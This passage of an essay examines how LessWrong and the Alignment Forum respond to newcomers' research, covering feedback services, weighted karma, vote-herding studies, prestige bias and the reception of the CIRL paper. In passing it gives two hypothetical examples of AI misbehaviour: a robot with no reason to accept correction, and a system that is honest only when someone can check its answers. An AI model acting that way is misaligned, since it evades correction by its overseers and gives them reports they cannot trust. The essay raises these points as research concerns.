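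Authors were more likely to stay on Reddit when the replies they got contained words of friendship and agreement, and more likely to leave when the replies contained swearing. Phrases typical of spam, such as "car insurance", also predicted leaving, perhaps because an advertisement was the only reply these authors got. So did the words "therapy" and "depressed", but as Klugman suggests, many of these authors had probably created a throwaway account to discuss a personal problem and never meant to use it again.

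Comments can accurately predict which newcomers leave without causing them to leave, because the comment and the departure may both result from the kind of post the person wrote. Klugman states that her design can't show whether the text of a comment caused anyone to leave. It also can't show the effect of silence, because every author in the sample got a comment. She found that people whose first posts drew more comments were more likely to return, but a lively, confident first post could lead to both.

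*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a reply. English Wikipedia assigns each new account a volunteer mentor, roughly at random, and the new editor can send the mentor questions. Of 34,073 newcomers who asked a question, 23% never got an answer. Those who got one were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the next two weeks. Among newcomers with similar editing histories and questions, the difference was only 1.8 points (22.2% against 20.3%), so more than half of the apparent benefit came from mentors answering people who were more likely to continue anyway. The remaining difference roughly halves if the two weeks start at the same moment for both groups.

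The effect of a reply varied widely with the type of question. A reply raised later editing by 3.4 points among people who asked about Wikipedia's rules, and by 2.4 points among those with a specific how-to question. It had no detectable effect on people who didn't know what to work on. Editors also did more afterwards when the reply came quickly or stayed close to their question, although the replies may not have been the cause.

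If something similar is true of LessWrong, a newcomer who asks whether step three of an argument follows has more to gain from an answer than one who asks what everyone thinks of it. But Zhou and colleagues measured editing, and a researcher can keep posting for years without learning that an early assumption was wrong.

### Remedies that people have tried or proposed

The most ambitious remedy was a peer review project, in which three researchers had started writing detailed, academic-style reviews of selected Alignment Forum posts. When somebody asked under Murphy's post whether the project was still going, one of the three answered that it was "dead at the moment" because none of them had enough time. Murphy had thought of his own idea as a less demanding complement to theirs, since many posts would benefit from one person reading them and writing down a first impression.

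LessWrong has had more success with feedback on drafts. In 2021 it began offering free help to anyone with at least 100 karma, and promised to find a copy editor, a peer or an expert, depending on what the author needed. By 2025 the feedback button on the editing page opened a chat with one professional editor, Justis. He writes in *PSA: The LessWrong Feedback Service* (2025) that he checks everything from typos to whether the argument basically makes sense, usually within about a day, and can follow most technical drafts. Several users replied that he had made their writing clearer, often by asking what they meant by "this" and "that".

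The service therefore works well for unclear writing, and probably also catches some bad arguments before publication. But one editor can't know the earlier literature on every alignment topic, and the karma requirement excludes most of the people who need help with a first post. Users objected to this requirement when the service started. One of them had tried to give feedback to everyone who entered an alignment research competition, and had found it very valuable for both reviewer and entrants. The team replied that people could earn the required 100 karma just by commenting, and that without a minimum it would get many requests from people who had put little work into their drafts. It offered to consider exceptions, especially for researchers who had written a lot elsewhere.

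Justis also runs a version of the same service on the EA Forum, but only for users with 200 karma, according to *PSA: EA Forum Feedback Service*. An earlier feedback service there was in wide demand but ended in 2021 when the staff member who provided it changed jobs, as Aaron records in *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*. Like the peer-review project, it depended on very few people.

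Authors can also try to make their posts easier to answer. One commenter on *Writing That Provokes Comments* had begun publishing posts halfway through an investigation. They shared tentative conclusions with some sources, asked readers what they doubted, and finished only the parts that people cared about, but they weren't yet sure that this worked. A blogger said that what seemed to be their worst posts had once received the most comments, and recommended posting half-formed ideas supported by facts and references. Someone else suggested asking readers for arguments against the weakest section.

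Ending a post with a specific question takes little effort, and the Usenet and Wikipedia results both give some reason to expect that it helps. Posting a deliberately unfinished draft is riskier for a newcomer, because the moderators may reject it before it reaches the readers who would have corrected it.

Jon Garcia, commenting on Murphy's post, proposed letting authors or readers flag a post as needing feedback. The site would return it to the front page from time to time, less often as comments came in. Murphy wanted authors to be able to keep the flag if the first comment didn't help. The discussion also covered a limit of two or three flagged posts per author, and double karma for people who commented on them, with the extra taken from the author's karma. LessWrong doesn't appear to have built any of this.

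Participants in the same discussion asked whether a bad comment is better than none. One researcher said that any interaction was deeply motivating and that getting none was demotivating, and wanted guidance for people unsure whether to post a quick thought. Murphy favoured posting it, because a remark that seems obvious to the commenter may be exactly what the author needs.

A German bargain-hunting site, mydealz, tested something close to both ideas. In October 2016 it began showing a note above the comment box on each member's first deal, asking others to offer tips or simply thank the newcomer. Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities*, compared newcomers' deals with everyone else's in the 90 days before and after the change. The note increased comments on newcomers' deals by 54% and made them slightly more positive. Newcomers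 who posted under the new system were 10% more likely to post another deal within a year, but their later deals were no better. Pethig and colleagues think the likely reason is that the extra comments contained little newcomers could learn from.

A flag on LessWrong might therefore fill empty threads without improving anybody's research, particularly if it invited thanks. The discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests inviting requests for explanation instead. The reader who wanted the monotonicity principle explained without symbols had no expertise to offer and needed only a few sentences to ask, but the question concerned an important part of the theory, and the author had to answer it in public. Readers who feel unqualified to criticise a post could ask that kind of question far more often than they do.

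## How karma decides which criticisms are seen

When a critic replies to a newcomer, votes affect how many people read the exchange and what they expect of each side before reading it. A newcomer without a supervisor may also read the scores as the field's opinion of the work. LessWrong publishes its voting rules, and researchers have run large experiments on votes at other sites. The evidence on LessWrong's own voters is limited to one small experiment from 2012 and the impressions of moderators and users.

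### How much each vote counts

LessWrong's FAQ asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. One click casts a normal vote, worth one point, or two points once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, whose value depends much more on the voter's karma. A help page by jimrandomh and others gave these values in April 2025:

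| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The site's code sets the actual value of a vote, and the team has changed it before. According to a comment on the FAQ, normal votes could be worth three points until the team capped them at two in February 2020.

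If everyone cast only normal votes, the most established user's vote would count at most twice as much as a newcomer's. The large differences come from strong votes, so they depend on how often established users cast them, which nobody has published. Some long-standing users have written that they used strong votes less as those votes gained weight, because ten points can outweigh the rest of an ordinary comment's score. Others worry that this restraint won't last if people start to suspect everyone else of voting at full strength.

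According to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a comment also automatically starts with its author's normal upvote, and a post with its author's strong upvote. By the table above, a newcomer's post would start at one point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma at ten. The front page ranks posts by score and age, so the established author has a head start before anyone has read either post.

### What readers see

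Suppose a critic objects to a newcomer's post and the newcomer replies. The reply starts at 1 point because of the newcomer's automatic upvote. Four readers with less than 1,000 karma each give it a normal upvote, which raises it to 5. Then a user with 25,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, which subtracts ten points and leaves it at −5. A normal downvote from the same user would have left it at +3.

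Four of the five voters liked the answer, but its score suggests that readers rejected it. Hovering over the score shows how many people voted, but not how many voted each way. Five downvotes, four worth one point each and one worth two, could produce the same total. The lost points also come off the newcomer's karma, which can trigger a rate limit on further replies.

LessWrong shows the author's name, karma and agreement score above each comment. *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment* argues that this makes it harder for readers to form an independent opinion, and proposes moving some of the information below the text or hiding scores for the first hour. One of the site's developers replied that people read only a minority of what they scroll past (about 10% in the developer's own case) and need to know whether a comment has 2 points or 35 before they start reading. Readers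 who want to be less influenced by reputation can already hide usernames in their settings.

The developer also wanted the site to move poor comments to the bottom and collapse them almost immediately, so that reading them takes an extra click. The original LessWrong collapsed comments that scored below −4, according to a reader's comment under CannibalSmith's *Positivist's guide to voting*. That rule would hide the newcomer's answer, which scored −5. The present site still collapses low-scoring comments, and the developer said that even the page listing all posts hides a post by default at −5.

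Collapsing a comment probably matters more than moving it down the page. The developer said that even very popular posts tend to have only five to ten top-level comments, so a determined reader can reach the last one. Position still has some effect in lists of this length, at least for posts. In an experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people looked at screenshots of ten Reddit posts and chose up to three to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%, although few participants thought position had influenced them. Showing or hiding vote and comment counts made no significant difference. Position didn't change how trustworthy or well made people thought a post was.

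If comments work the same way, burying an answer means fewer people read it, but those who do don't think worse of it. However, all ten posts in each screenshot came from Reddit's popular feed and had presumably done well, so the experiment is weak evidence about comments with negative scores.

An objection that stays visible while the reply to it is hidden could seriously harm a post's reception. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) added comments at random to a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15 to 43% compared with no comments, whereas supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. Readers of technical research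 may be harder to sway than people reading political posts, but they often know less about the subject, which makes an objection harder to counter.

### Whether early votes influence later ones

A single unfair downvote would matter less if later voters judged the comment on its merits. The only relevant experiment on LessWrong dates from 2012, when a user noticed that many high-scoring posts had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted". *LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, tested whether such comments caused the high scores.

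Gwern opened a second account and posted some genuine comments from it so that it would look like an ordinary user. After publishing a post, he flipped a coin. On heads, the second account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "very interesting", and on tails it commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not enough math". The account did not vote on the posts, so any effect had to come from the comments. Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later. Other frequent authors he recruited also used the account on their own posts. He had planned to continue for a year but lost interest after about six months, with results for 17 posts.

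The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. If the comments had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). One post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the first average falls to 33 and the p-value rises to 0.20. Gwern also tried a model that gave a far smaller p-value, but that model is valid only if each point of karma arrives independently of the others, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

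These results are compatible with no effect and with an effect large enough to halve a post's score. Gwern argued that a sample of 17 posts could produce a statistically significant result only if a single comment had an enormous influence, which he thought unlikely. He also doubted that ten points of karma mattered much. They may not matter much to a regular user, but a newcomer can hit a rate limit by losing far fewer.

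The planted comments themselves had clearer results. Gwern estimated that the negative ones ended at about −6 on average and the positive ones just below zero, although both gave equally empty reasons. He concluded that LessWrong is hostile to badly reasoned criticism but tolerates "fluffy praise." In the LessWrong discussion of his results, one reader said that silly but positive comments tend to drift back up to zero after a downvote, and considered this a dangerous weakness because it rewards people who conform without thinking well. Another reader objected that the stock reasons were so nonsensical that both kinds of comment seemed mad.

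This double standard spares newcomers some worthless objections but leaves worthless praise in view. It may also deter readers from commenting when they have a doubt they can't fully justify, such as a suspected gap in a proof. Gwern's negative comments contained nothing specific to the post, so they don't show how voters treat such doubts.

The following year, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) reported a much larger experiment in *Social influence bias*. They worked with a social news site they couldn't name. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments an extra upvote or downvote at random and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated one. The artificially upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*,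 describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's score depends partly on which votes came first.

An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other people to upvote the comment, and these upvotes outweighed the downvotes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 1,942 comments were artificially downvoted, and all the comments in the experiment together received 308,515 later ratings, or about three each. The typical comment therefore had few voters, as on LessWrong.

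The herding also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Alignment research could plausibly resemble either group. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence at Microsoft Research, wondered whether the corrections reflected a habit of positive voting peculiar to that site. He also noted that friends often cancelled a downvote, but a newcomer to LessWrong has few friends there to do this.

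Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got a very different result for downvotes. Over several months in 2013 and 2014, their software randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, then checked its score four days later.

| One random vote | Change in a post's average final score | Change in a comment's average final score |
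|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11% | No significant rise |
| Downvote | −5% | −37% |

Glenski and Weninger explain the difference by how the two sites arranged comments. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied listed them by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where it was and people could correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200. In a large thread, one downvote may be enough to push a comment out of sight, and users who don't see it can't correct its score. This explanation is plausible, but Glenski and Weninger couldn't test it because they didn't record where each comment stood on the page. They also found that a vote's effect on a comment faded when the vote came half an hour or an hour after the comment was posted.

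LessWrong falls between the two sites. It ranks and collapses comments by score, as Reddit does, but its threads are usually short enough to read in full. Some users do correct scores. The developer who defended showing scores said they often use a strong upvote to "rescue" comments and posts that have accidentally annoyed someone, and often withdraw it once other people have upvoted. The developer opposed hiding early scores partly because that would make these rescues impossible. The practice resembles the correction that Muchnik and colleagues found, except that a few powerful voters can do it alone, and it protects a newcomer only if one of them happens to see the comment or post.

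Many LessWrong users also seem to vote towards the score they think a comment deserves, and don't vote once it has reached that score. A member of the site's team guessed from interviews that 30 to 60% did this. These voters would counteract bandwagon voting, and would bring an undervalued comment back up if they found it.

An upvote can also bring a reply. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. Their sample included 22,856 users. An upvote made a question more visible and more likely to get an answer. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the people whose questions had received an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. A second upvote had no additional effect on how much the asker took part afterwards. An early upvote on a newcomer's post may therefore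 help to attract criticism, even if the voter doesn't comment.

### Votes deep in a thread

The exchange that tests a post usually happens several levels down in the comment thread. A critic objects at the top level, the author answers, the critic explains why the answer fails, and the author tries again. Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, thinks few people are still voting by then.

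In his account, a critical question or remark at the top level usually gains upvotes because readers rarely downvote that kind of comment. Fewer people vote on each of the next three or four replies. He suspects that about three levels deep, almost all the votes come from LessWrong's moderators and a very small group of extremely active users with a strong interest in the critic. If the moderators abstain, the scores of the critic's replies rise and those of the author's replies fall. If they vote, scores swing sharply in both directions, because everyone still voting has very strong votes.

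The arithmetic supports Habryka's concern. Suppose 15 people give a top-level comment normal upvotes worth two points each. A strong downvote of ten points lowers its score from 30 to 20, and it still looks popular. If only two people read far enough to upvote the author's third reply, the same downvote lowers that reply's score from 4 to −6. The strong voter then decides how the whole exchange looks, and an author trying to find out what the site's users think of their work would be learning what one person thinks.

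Habryka gave this account as one of his reasons for a ban, and he was describing threads involving one particular commenter. He wrote that he doesn't look at vote data and wasn't confident in his explanation. Voting is anonymous even to administrators, who look at individual votes only when they suspect serious abuse. But the site displays the number of votes on every comment, so anyone could check part of the account by counting voters at each level of a sample of threads. The counts would show whether fewer people vote at deeper levels, but not which people still do.

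Voters probably do become fewer deeper in a thread. Readers have to remember more of the argument with each reply, and those who have already decided who is right have little reason to continue. In a technical dispute, the few who remain may be the best judges, so their votes could be more accurate than votes on top-level comments. They could also be the participants' allies, and a newcomer can't tell which from the score.

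Strong votes are also less anonymous in a quiet thread. If a comment drops by ten points a minute after its author contradicted someone with 25,000 karma, the author can guess who downvoted it but can't be sure. One experienced user found this more uncomfortable than votes with names attached.

### What the agreement vote changed

When a comment has only one score, a downvote can mean that the comment is badly argued or irrelevant, or that the voter disagrees with it. In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote on comments for agreement and disagreement, which doesn't affect the author's karma or the comment's position on the page. A strong argument for an unpopular conclusion can therefore have 20 karma and −15 agreement and still appear near the top.

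Voting on agreement separately from karma was an improvement for criticism. A reader who thinks an objection is wrong but worth answering can now register both opinions, and the critic can see that readers valued the objection without accepting it. A newcomer whose answer has high karma and low agreement learns that people found it worth reading but not convincing. Under the old system, the same answer might have ended up at zero, which looks the same as indifference.

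Separating karma from agreement works only if people vote on them separately. When the separation was introduced, users predicted that the two would usually go together, and some have since complained that voters still reward comments they agree with. One user disliked the separation itself and thought agreement should affect a comment's position, since they were more inclined to recommend a comment they believed.

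Posts have no agreement vote, so a downvote on a post is still ambiguous. If a comment makes three claims and two are right, the agreement vote doesn't show which claim people reject. Agreement voting may also lead to fewer substantive replies. One user feared that clicking "disagree" would satisfy the urge that used to make them write a comment and work out exactly what they objected to.

Agreement votes can be strong too, so a few established users can dominate the agreement score as easily as the karma score. A user in the *EA Forum feature suggestion thread* pointed out that authors don't automatically agree with their own comments, so when two people argue and each votes against the other, both comments show negative agreement and it looks as if everyone else has rejected both. Unequal vote strength makes this worse for a newcomer. A critic with 25,000 karma can give the newcomer's answer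 −10 agreement, while a newcomer with 10 karma can give the critic's comment only −2. Readers who don't know that nobody else has voted would think the newcomer had lost badly. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, avoids some of this confusion by showing how many people agreed and how many disagreed.

### The arguments over weighted votes

LessWrong's FAQ says that weighted voting gives people who have earned the community's respect and trust more influence than new accounts. Supporters of weighted voting think it protects the site from crowds. On Reddit, a post that reaches the front page attracts votes from people who know nothing about the community it came from, and they can outvote the regulars. With weighted votes, ten people with 25,000 karma each can match a hundred new arrivals. But new users already need a little karma before they can vote, which stops most of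 a sudden crowd from voting at all.

Weighted votes are a weaker defence against sockpuppets, the extra accounts that one person uses to vote several times. They do make this harder, because if all votes were equal, one fake account could cancel any real user's vote. But under the present table, five accounts with 10 karma each can cast strong votes worth ten points in total, as much as a strong vote from one account with 25,000 karma. The site relies much more on its ban on sockpuppets and mass voting, and on the moderators' power to cancel an offender's past votes.

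Supporters also argue that newcomers don't know the site's standards and that high karma is a sign of good judgement. Henry, a user of the EA Forum, which took its voting system from LessWrong, started a long debate on whether this is true. One supporter thought that writers with a lot of karma tend to have good taste, and mostly agreed when posts fell below zero. This agreement is weak evidence, because a regular who shares the other regulars' taste would approve of the results even if that taste were bad. An opponent answered that karma mainly goes to people who comment often in the forum's usual tone.

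*Improving on the Karma System* (Max Harms, 2021) proposes that users gain voting influence by judging posts well, rather than by earning karma for their writing. Users would rate posts from half a star to five stars. Moderators would carefully assess a sample of posts, and users whose ratings came close to theirs would gain influence. Harms also complains that people who skim and vote on everything have more effect than people who think before voting, and his proposal would help with this too. However, it would make the moderators' judgement the standard, so it wouldn't help when the moderators themselves misjudge an unfamiliar idea.

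Henry's own worry was that people who hold the dominant view upvote each other, gain stronger votes, and use them to reward the same view and hide dissent. The table shows where this is likely to happen, because weighted votes give regulars a great deal of power over newcomers but little extra power over other regulars of about the same standing. Suppose 67 regulars with 10,000 karma each oppose 33 regulars with 5,000 each. If everyone casts a strong vote, the majority wins by 603 points to 264, or 2.3 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if all votes were equal. If the 33 are instead newcomers with 10 karma each, the majority wins by 603 to 66, or about 9 to 1.

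The loop also requires the regulars to share a view. One participant in Henry's debate doubted that they do, since the EA Forum's most upvoted users include some of the movement's sharpest critics, Habryka among them. Others said they still saw unpopular arguments get upvotes and change minds when the reasoning was good. Someone who had mostly stopped using the forum replied that people put off by the voting system leave, so a poll of the remaining users will make the system look better than it is. None of these participants had data. On LessWrong, the regulars' disagreements may give some protection to a newcomer who takes a side in one of them, but less to a newcomer who questions something all the regulars take for granted.

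A minority with heavier votes can also override a clear majority. A participant in Henry's debate imagined a comment that nine people upvoted for two points each and three people strongly downvoted for 9, 8 and 7 points. The comment would end at −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. The nine could have prevented this by casting strong votes themselves, but they could not have known they were in the majority.

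Two proposals would address this without making all votes equal. The participant suggested hiding a comment only if more people had downvoted it than upvoted it. In the discussion of *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment*, someone proposed requiring at least two downvotes, of any strength, before a comment collapses. Either rule would have kept the newcomer's answer open in the example of the four upvotes and the single strong downvote. The answer would still show −5, but readers could judge whether it met the objection.

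## What a prominent commenter's objection does to a thread

Well-known users' votes carry more weight, but these users can also affect a newcomer's thread without voting, because other readers recognise their names. A prominent critic may simply have a better argument than anyone else. Readers may also take the critic's interest as a sign that the post deserves attention, or the critic's opinion as a sign of which side to take. Researchers have tested the effects of names in experiments elsewhere, but the evidence from LessWrong is mostly participants' own accounts.

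One comment can work in all of these ways. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued in a post that the alignment problems at different interfaces (the boundaries between systems) may interact strongly, although the usual approach treats each one separately. Yudkowsky's reply began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" and argued, in Oliver Habryka's later paraphrase, that one of these boundaries is very different from the others. Yudkowsky's name was likely to attract readers, and he opened by telling them what the right people already believed.

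Kulveit complained that the reply never considered what would follow if his premise were true. Readers hadn't all sided with Yudkowsky. His comment had an Alignment Forum score of only 1 until Kulveit linked to it during an argument on Twitter, and Kulveit inferred from the low score that experienced users had downvoted it. The score then rose, and Kulveit guessed that this was mostly tribal.

### The same words under two names

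Suppose a newcomer's post concludes that a training method makes an AI system honest. A critic comments that the newcomer tested the system only on questions whose answers people could check, so it may have learned to be honest only when someone could catch it lying. Half of LessWrong's readers, chosen at random, see this comment under a famous researcher's name, and the rest see it under a name nobody knows.

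If more people read a comment when it appears under a famous name than under an unknown one, the name has attracted attention. If those readers are also more likely to think the objection succeeds, the name may have influenced their judgment. However, a famous name could attract a different kind of reader, so a fair test would have everyone read the comment before asking what they thought. The share of readers convinced when the critic is unknown then shows how persuasive the argument is without a reputation behind it.

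Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, came close to running this experiment. For 89 weeks on a news site similar to Reddit, they randomly showed or hid the usernames on nearly 350,000 comments and recorded how more than 6,400 viewers responded. In an early description, *New Working Paper*, Taylor (2014) reports that the name on any given comment was hidden from 5% of viewers.

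Commenters with better reputations got more upvotes even when viewers couldn't see their names, presumably because they wrote better comments. Showing the names increased this advantage and accounted for about 28% of it. Reputable commenters also got fewer downvotes, and the names accounted for about 61% of that difference. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) reran the analysis on the same data in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* and got 26% and 60%. In both analyses, showing a reputable commenter's name had no detectable effect on replies beyond that of showing anyone's name.

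If LessWrong's readers behave similarly, an established critic's good objections would score well mostly on their merits, but the critic's weak ones would avoid downvotes that a stranger's would get. A newcomer would then see a weak objection with a respectable score and might reasonably think readers had found it convincing.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affects people who have agreed to read a whole paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The main comparison was among 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received the same manuscript with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither.

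| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Seeing Smith's name also led reviewers to give more favorable answers to all six specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They apparently thought the evidence itself was stronger.

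Some invitations named an author, which let Huber and colleagues measure attention separately. Of the researchers who answered, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Smith's famous name attracted reviewers, but the difference between naming Inoua, who was unknown, and naming nobody is small enough to be chance.

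Reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing that Inoua was the author judged it more leniently, and among them his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained large in both designs. LessWrong normally shows a commenter's name before anyone decides whether to read the comment, so the people who respond to a newcomer there may also include some who are unusually sympathetic.

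The comparison with LessWrong is loose for other reasons. Huber and colleagues used one manuscript and one pair of authors whose reputations were very far apart. The reviewers knew their reports would be used in a study of peer review, but not how it was designed. They judged a long paper in private, whereas someone reading a thread may need to check only a two-sentence objection and can see what others think of it. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* also warns that controlled studies of this bias are scarce, often cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

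Habryka opposes hiding names in review. He argues that reviewers need to estimate how likely a researcher is to have fabricated or selected experimental results, and that reputation helps them do so. That is a good reason to consider who ran an experiment, but a much weaker reason to consider who pointed out a gap in an argument, since readers can check the reasoning themselves.

### Viewpoint X

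An objection can also seem stronger than it is because most people in the thread share the critic's assumptions. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Rohin Shah gave this as his main reason for taking part less. He first called the shared outlook "the MIRI viewpoint", after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then renamed it "viewpoint X" because he hadn't defined it precisely. He associated it with five features:

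- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it
- a demand that any idea connect, by a chain of logical steps, to a full solution to AI safety
- a preference for exact precision over methods that tolerate errors
- security mindset, the habit of assuming that any weakness will cause a failure

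Shah disagreed most with the focus on utility functions and the preference for precision. He thought the other three were reasonable in moderation.

His evidence included the votes on his own series of posts about value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want. He had written the first two chapters to help people with viewpoint X understand the third, which contained the view he wanted to communicate. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two. Readers often drop out of a long series, which could explain the third chapter's votes but not why the first chapter's posts on misspecification, where a system's model of people is wrong, also scored lower.

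Shah also looked at about 20 recent Alignment Forum posts and, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, classified them all as viewpoint X. He couldn't remember any comments from outside that viewpoint. The sample was small, he classified the posts himself, and he published no scores. But he was an active participant who wanted the forum to work, and his account at least shows how uniform it looked to someone with another view.

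Shah thought he probably wouldn't find a critical comment useful if it came from someone with a certain viewpoint, but would feel obliged to answer it anyway. For example, if a post is about building systems that tolerate mistakes, a critic who points out that the method isn't exact is treating its purpose as a flaw. But a researcher who discounts criticism from everyone with a given viewpoint will miss the times when they are right, and a newcomer has less experience than Shah to judge when that is.

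This description is from 2019 and was already becoming less accurate then. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that many MIRI researchers had stopped demanding a logical path to a full solution, or had never demanded one, and Shah agreed. Kulveit has since written that LessWrong promotes the views of its MIRI-influenced core less than it used to, though it has developed new orthodoxies.

### Two classes of user

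Another participant in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* objected to how the Alignment Forum's membership appears on LessWrong. They said the omega symbols, separate karma and application process made members look like "the officially approved experts", and everyone else like a lower class. They thought people can't help noticing such signals, even if they try not to care. They had also read the list of members and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

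If that was right, readers who judged expertise by membership were partly measuring agreement with one school. The imbalance could also persist, because existing members help decide who joins. Few people object when academic journals and conferences select papers, but the Alignment Forum also restricts who can comment on a paper without approval.

The separate score can also work against deference. Kulveit used it to argue that experts disliked Yudkowsky's comment, an argument that depended on LessWrong showing the Alignment Forum's votes separately. A newcomer facing a famous critic could use the same information, provided enough Alignment Forum members had voted and the newcomer knew that the omega marks their score.

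### How LessWrong received Hadfield-Menell's work

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, started a long public dispute on Twitter about whether LessWrong drives away trained researchers. He is an outsider to the forum but not a junior researcher, although he was a graduate student when he, Stuart Russell and others wrote the paper at the centre of the dispute. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The robot has to work them out from the person's behaviour, which gives it a reason to keep learning from the person.

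Hadfield-Menell began with the experience of an economist who had posted a theoretical result on LessWrong, showing that alignment would have a certain property if certain assumptions held. According to Hadfield-Menell, the commenters kept objecting that the assumptions were false and never considered what followed from them. He wouldn't identify the post, so nobody could check his account. Habryka doubted it, and Hadfield-Menell turned to CIRL.

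He said he had meant CIRL as a language for describing alignment problems precisely, not as a solution to them. Yet for about ten years, people from the LessWrong community came to his laboratory and approached him at conferences to persuade him that it wasn't a solution. They argued, for example, that a robot would have no reason to accept correction once it had learned everything it could about human preferences, a problem he already understood. He thought critics should judge a paper by its claims, and that these critics had taken their opinion of his from Yudkowsky.

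Habryka replied that few ideas had received more attention. He counted more than 100 posts and 500 comments about CIRL on LessWrong, and had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He argued that people were answering Russell, who was much better known and had promoted CIRL as a new basis for AI development. He also argued that it was normal to interpret a paper in light of what its authors said elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on LessWrong. Habryka thought readers would have engaged with one in depth and quickly changed their minds.

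Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He had expected a response like Yudkowsky's to Kulveit and saw no reason to invite it. The case therefore can't show how LessWrong treats an outsider who answers critics in a thread, though it does show that hundreds of comments can miss an author's point. Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same research group, agreed that LessWrong had engaged with CIRL a lot, but not very well or charitably. He guessed that the typical commenter either hadn't read the paper or had read it after hearing bad things about it.

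Habryka said nobody had really written up the author's interpretation where LessWrong's users would have read it. But Chan quoted a post from Shah's value learning series, published on the site, which said that CIRL "is not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system." The misreading had survived even though a respected commenter had stated the correct reading. Habryka later conceded that people had engaged little with the use Hadfield-Menell had intended for the paper, and that many had probably made some kind of mistake.

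Hadfield-Menell also gave an example that didn't depend on anything Russell said in public. Habryka had cited a 2018 workshop paper as serious engagement. That paper was presented as relaxing an assumption in an earlier paper of Hadfield-Menell's to allow for a robot with a mistaken model of people, but the earlier paper had already analysed robots with mistaken models.

Chan recalled that academic reviewers, not just LessWrong commenters, had misread work of this kind as a proposed algorithm and criticised it for not being one. He also recalled that some papers from his own group had blurred the distinction. Prominence probably did affect the reception of CIRL, but the clearest influence was Russell's. Readers can end up arguing with a famous co-author's version of the work instead of a junior co-author's.

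Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who had also spent years correcting misreadings of CIRL, described a more general pattern. When he writes that something would help make AI go well, LessWrong commenters reliably object that it isn't enough. Sometimes the objection gets many upvotes and nobody points out that he never said it was enough. So he starts by stating that his proposal won't save the world on its own, and he estimates that this prevents about three quarters of these comments. Newcomers can easily do the same. He also thought the site had become more welcoming in the two years or so after GPT-4 appeared.

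### Whether approval feeds on itself

In a discussion of the alignment field's failings, one commenter feared a loop in which high-status researchers decide what counts as good work and thereby choose their own successors. The argument has four steps:

1. People are bad at judging which alignment research is good.
2. They therefore count research as good if high-status researchers approve of it.
3. Researchers gain status by producing work that meets this standard and by sharing the beliefs of those who set it.
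4. The current idea of good research becomes entrenched, whether or not it is correct.

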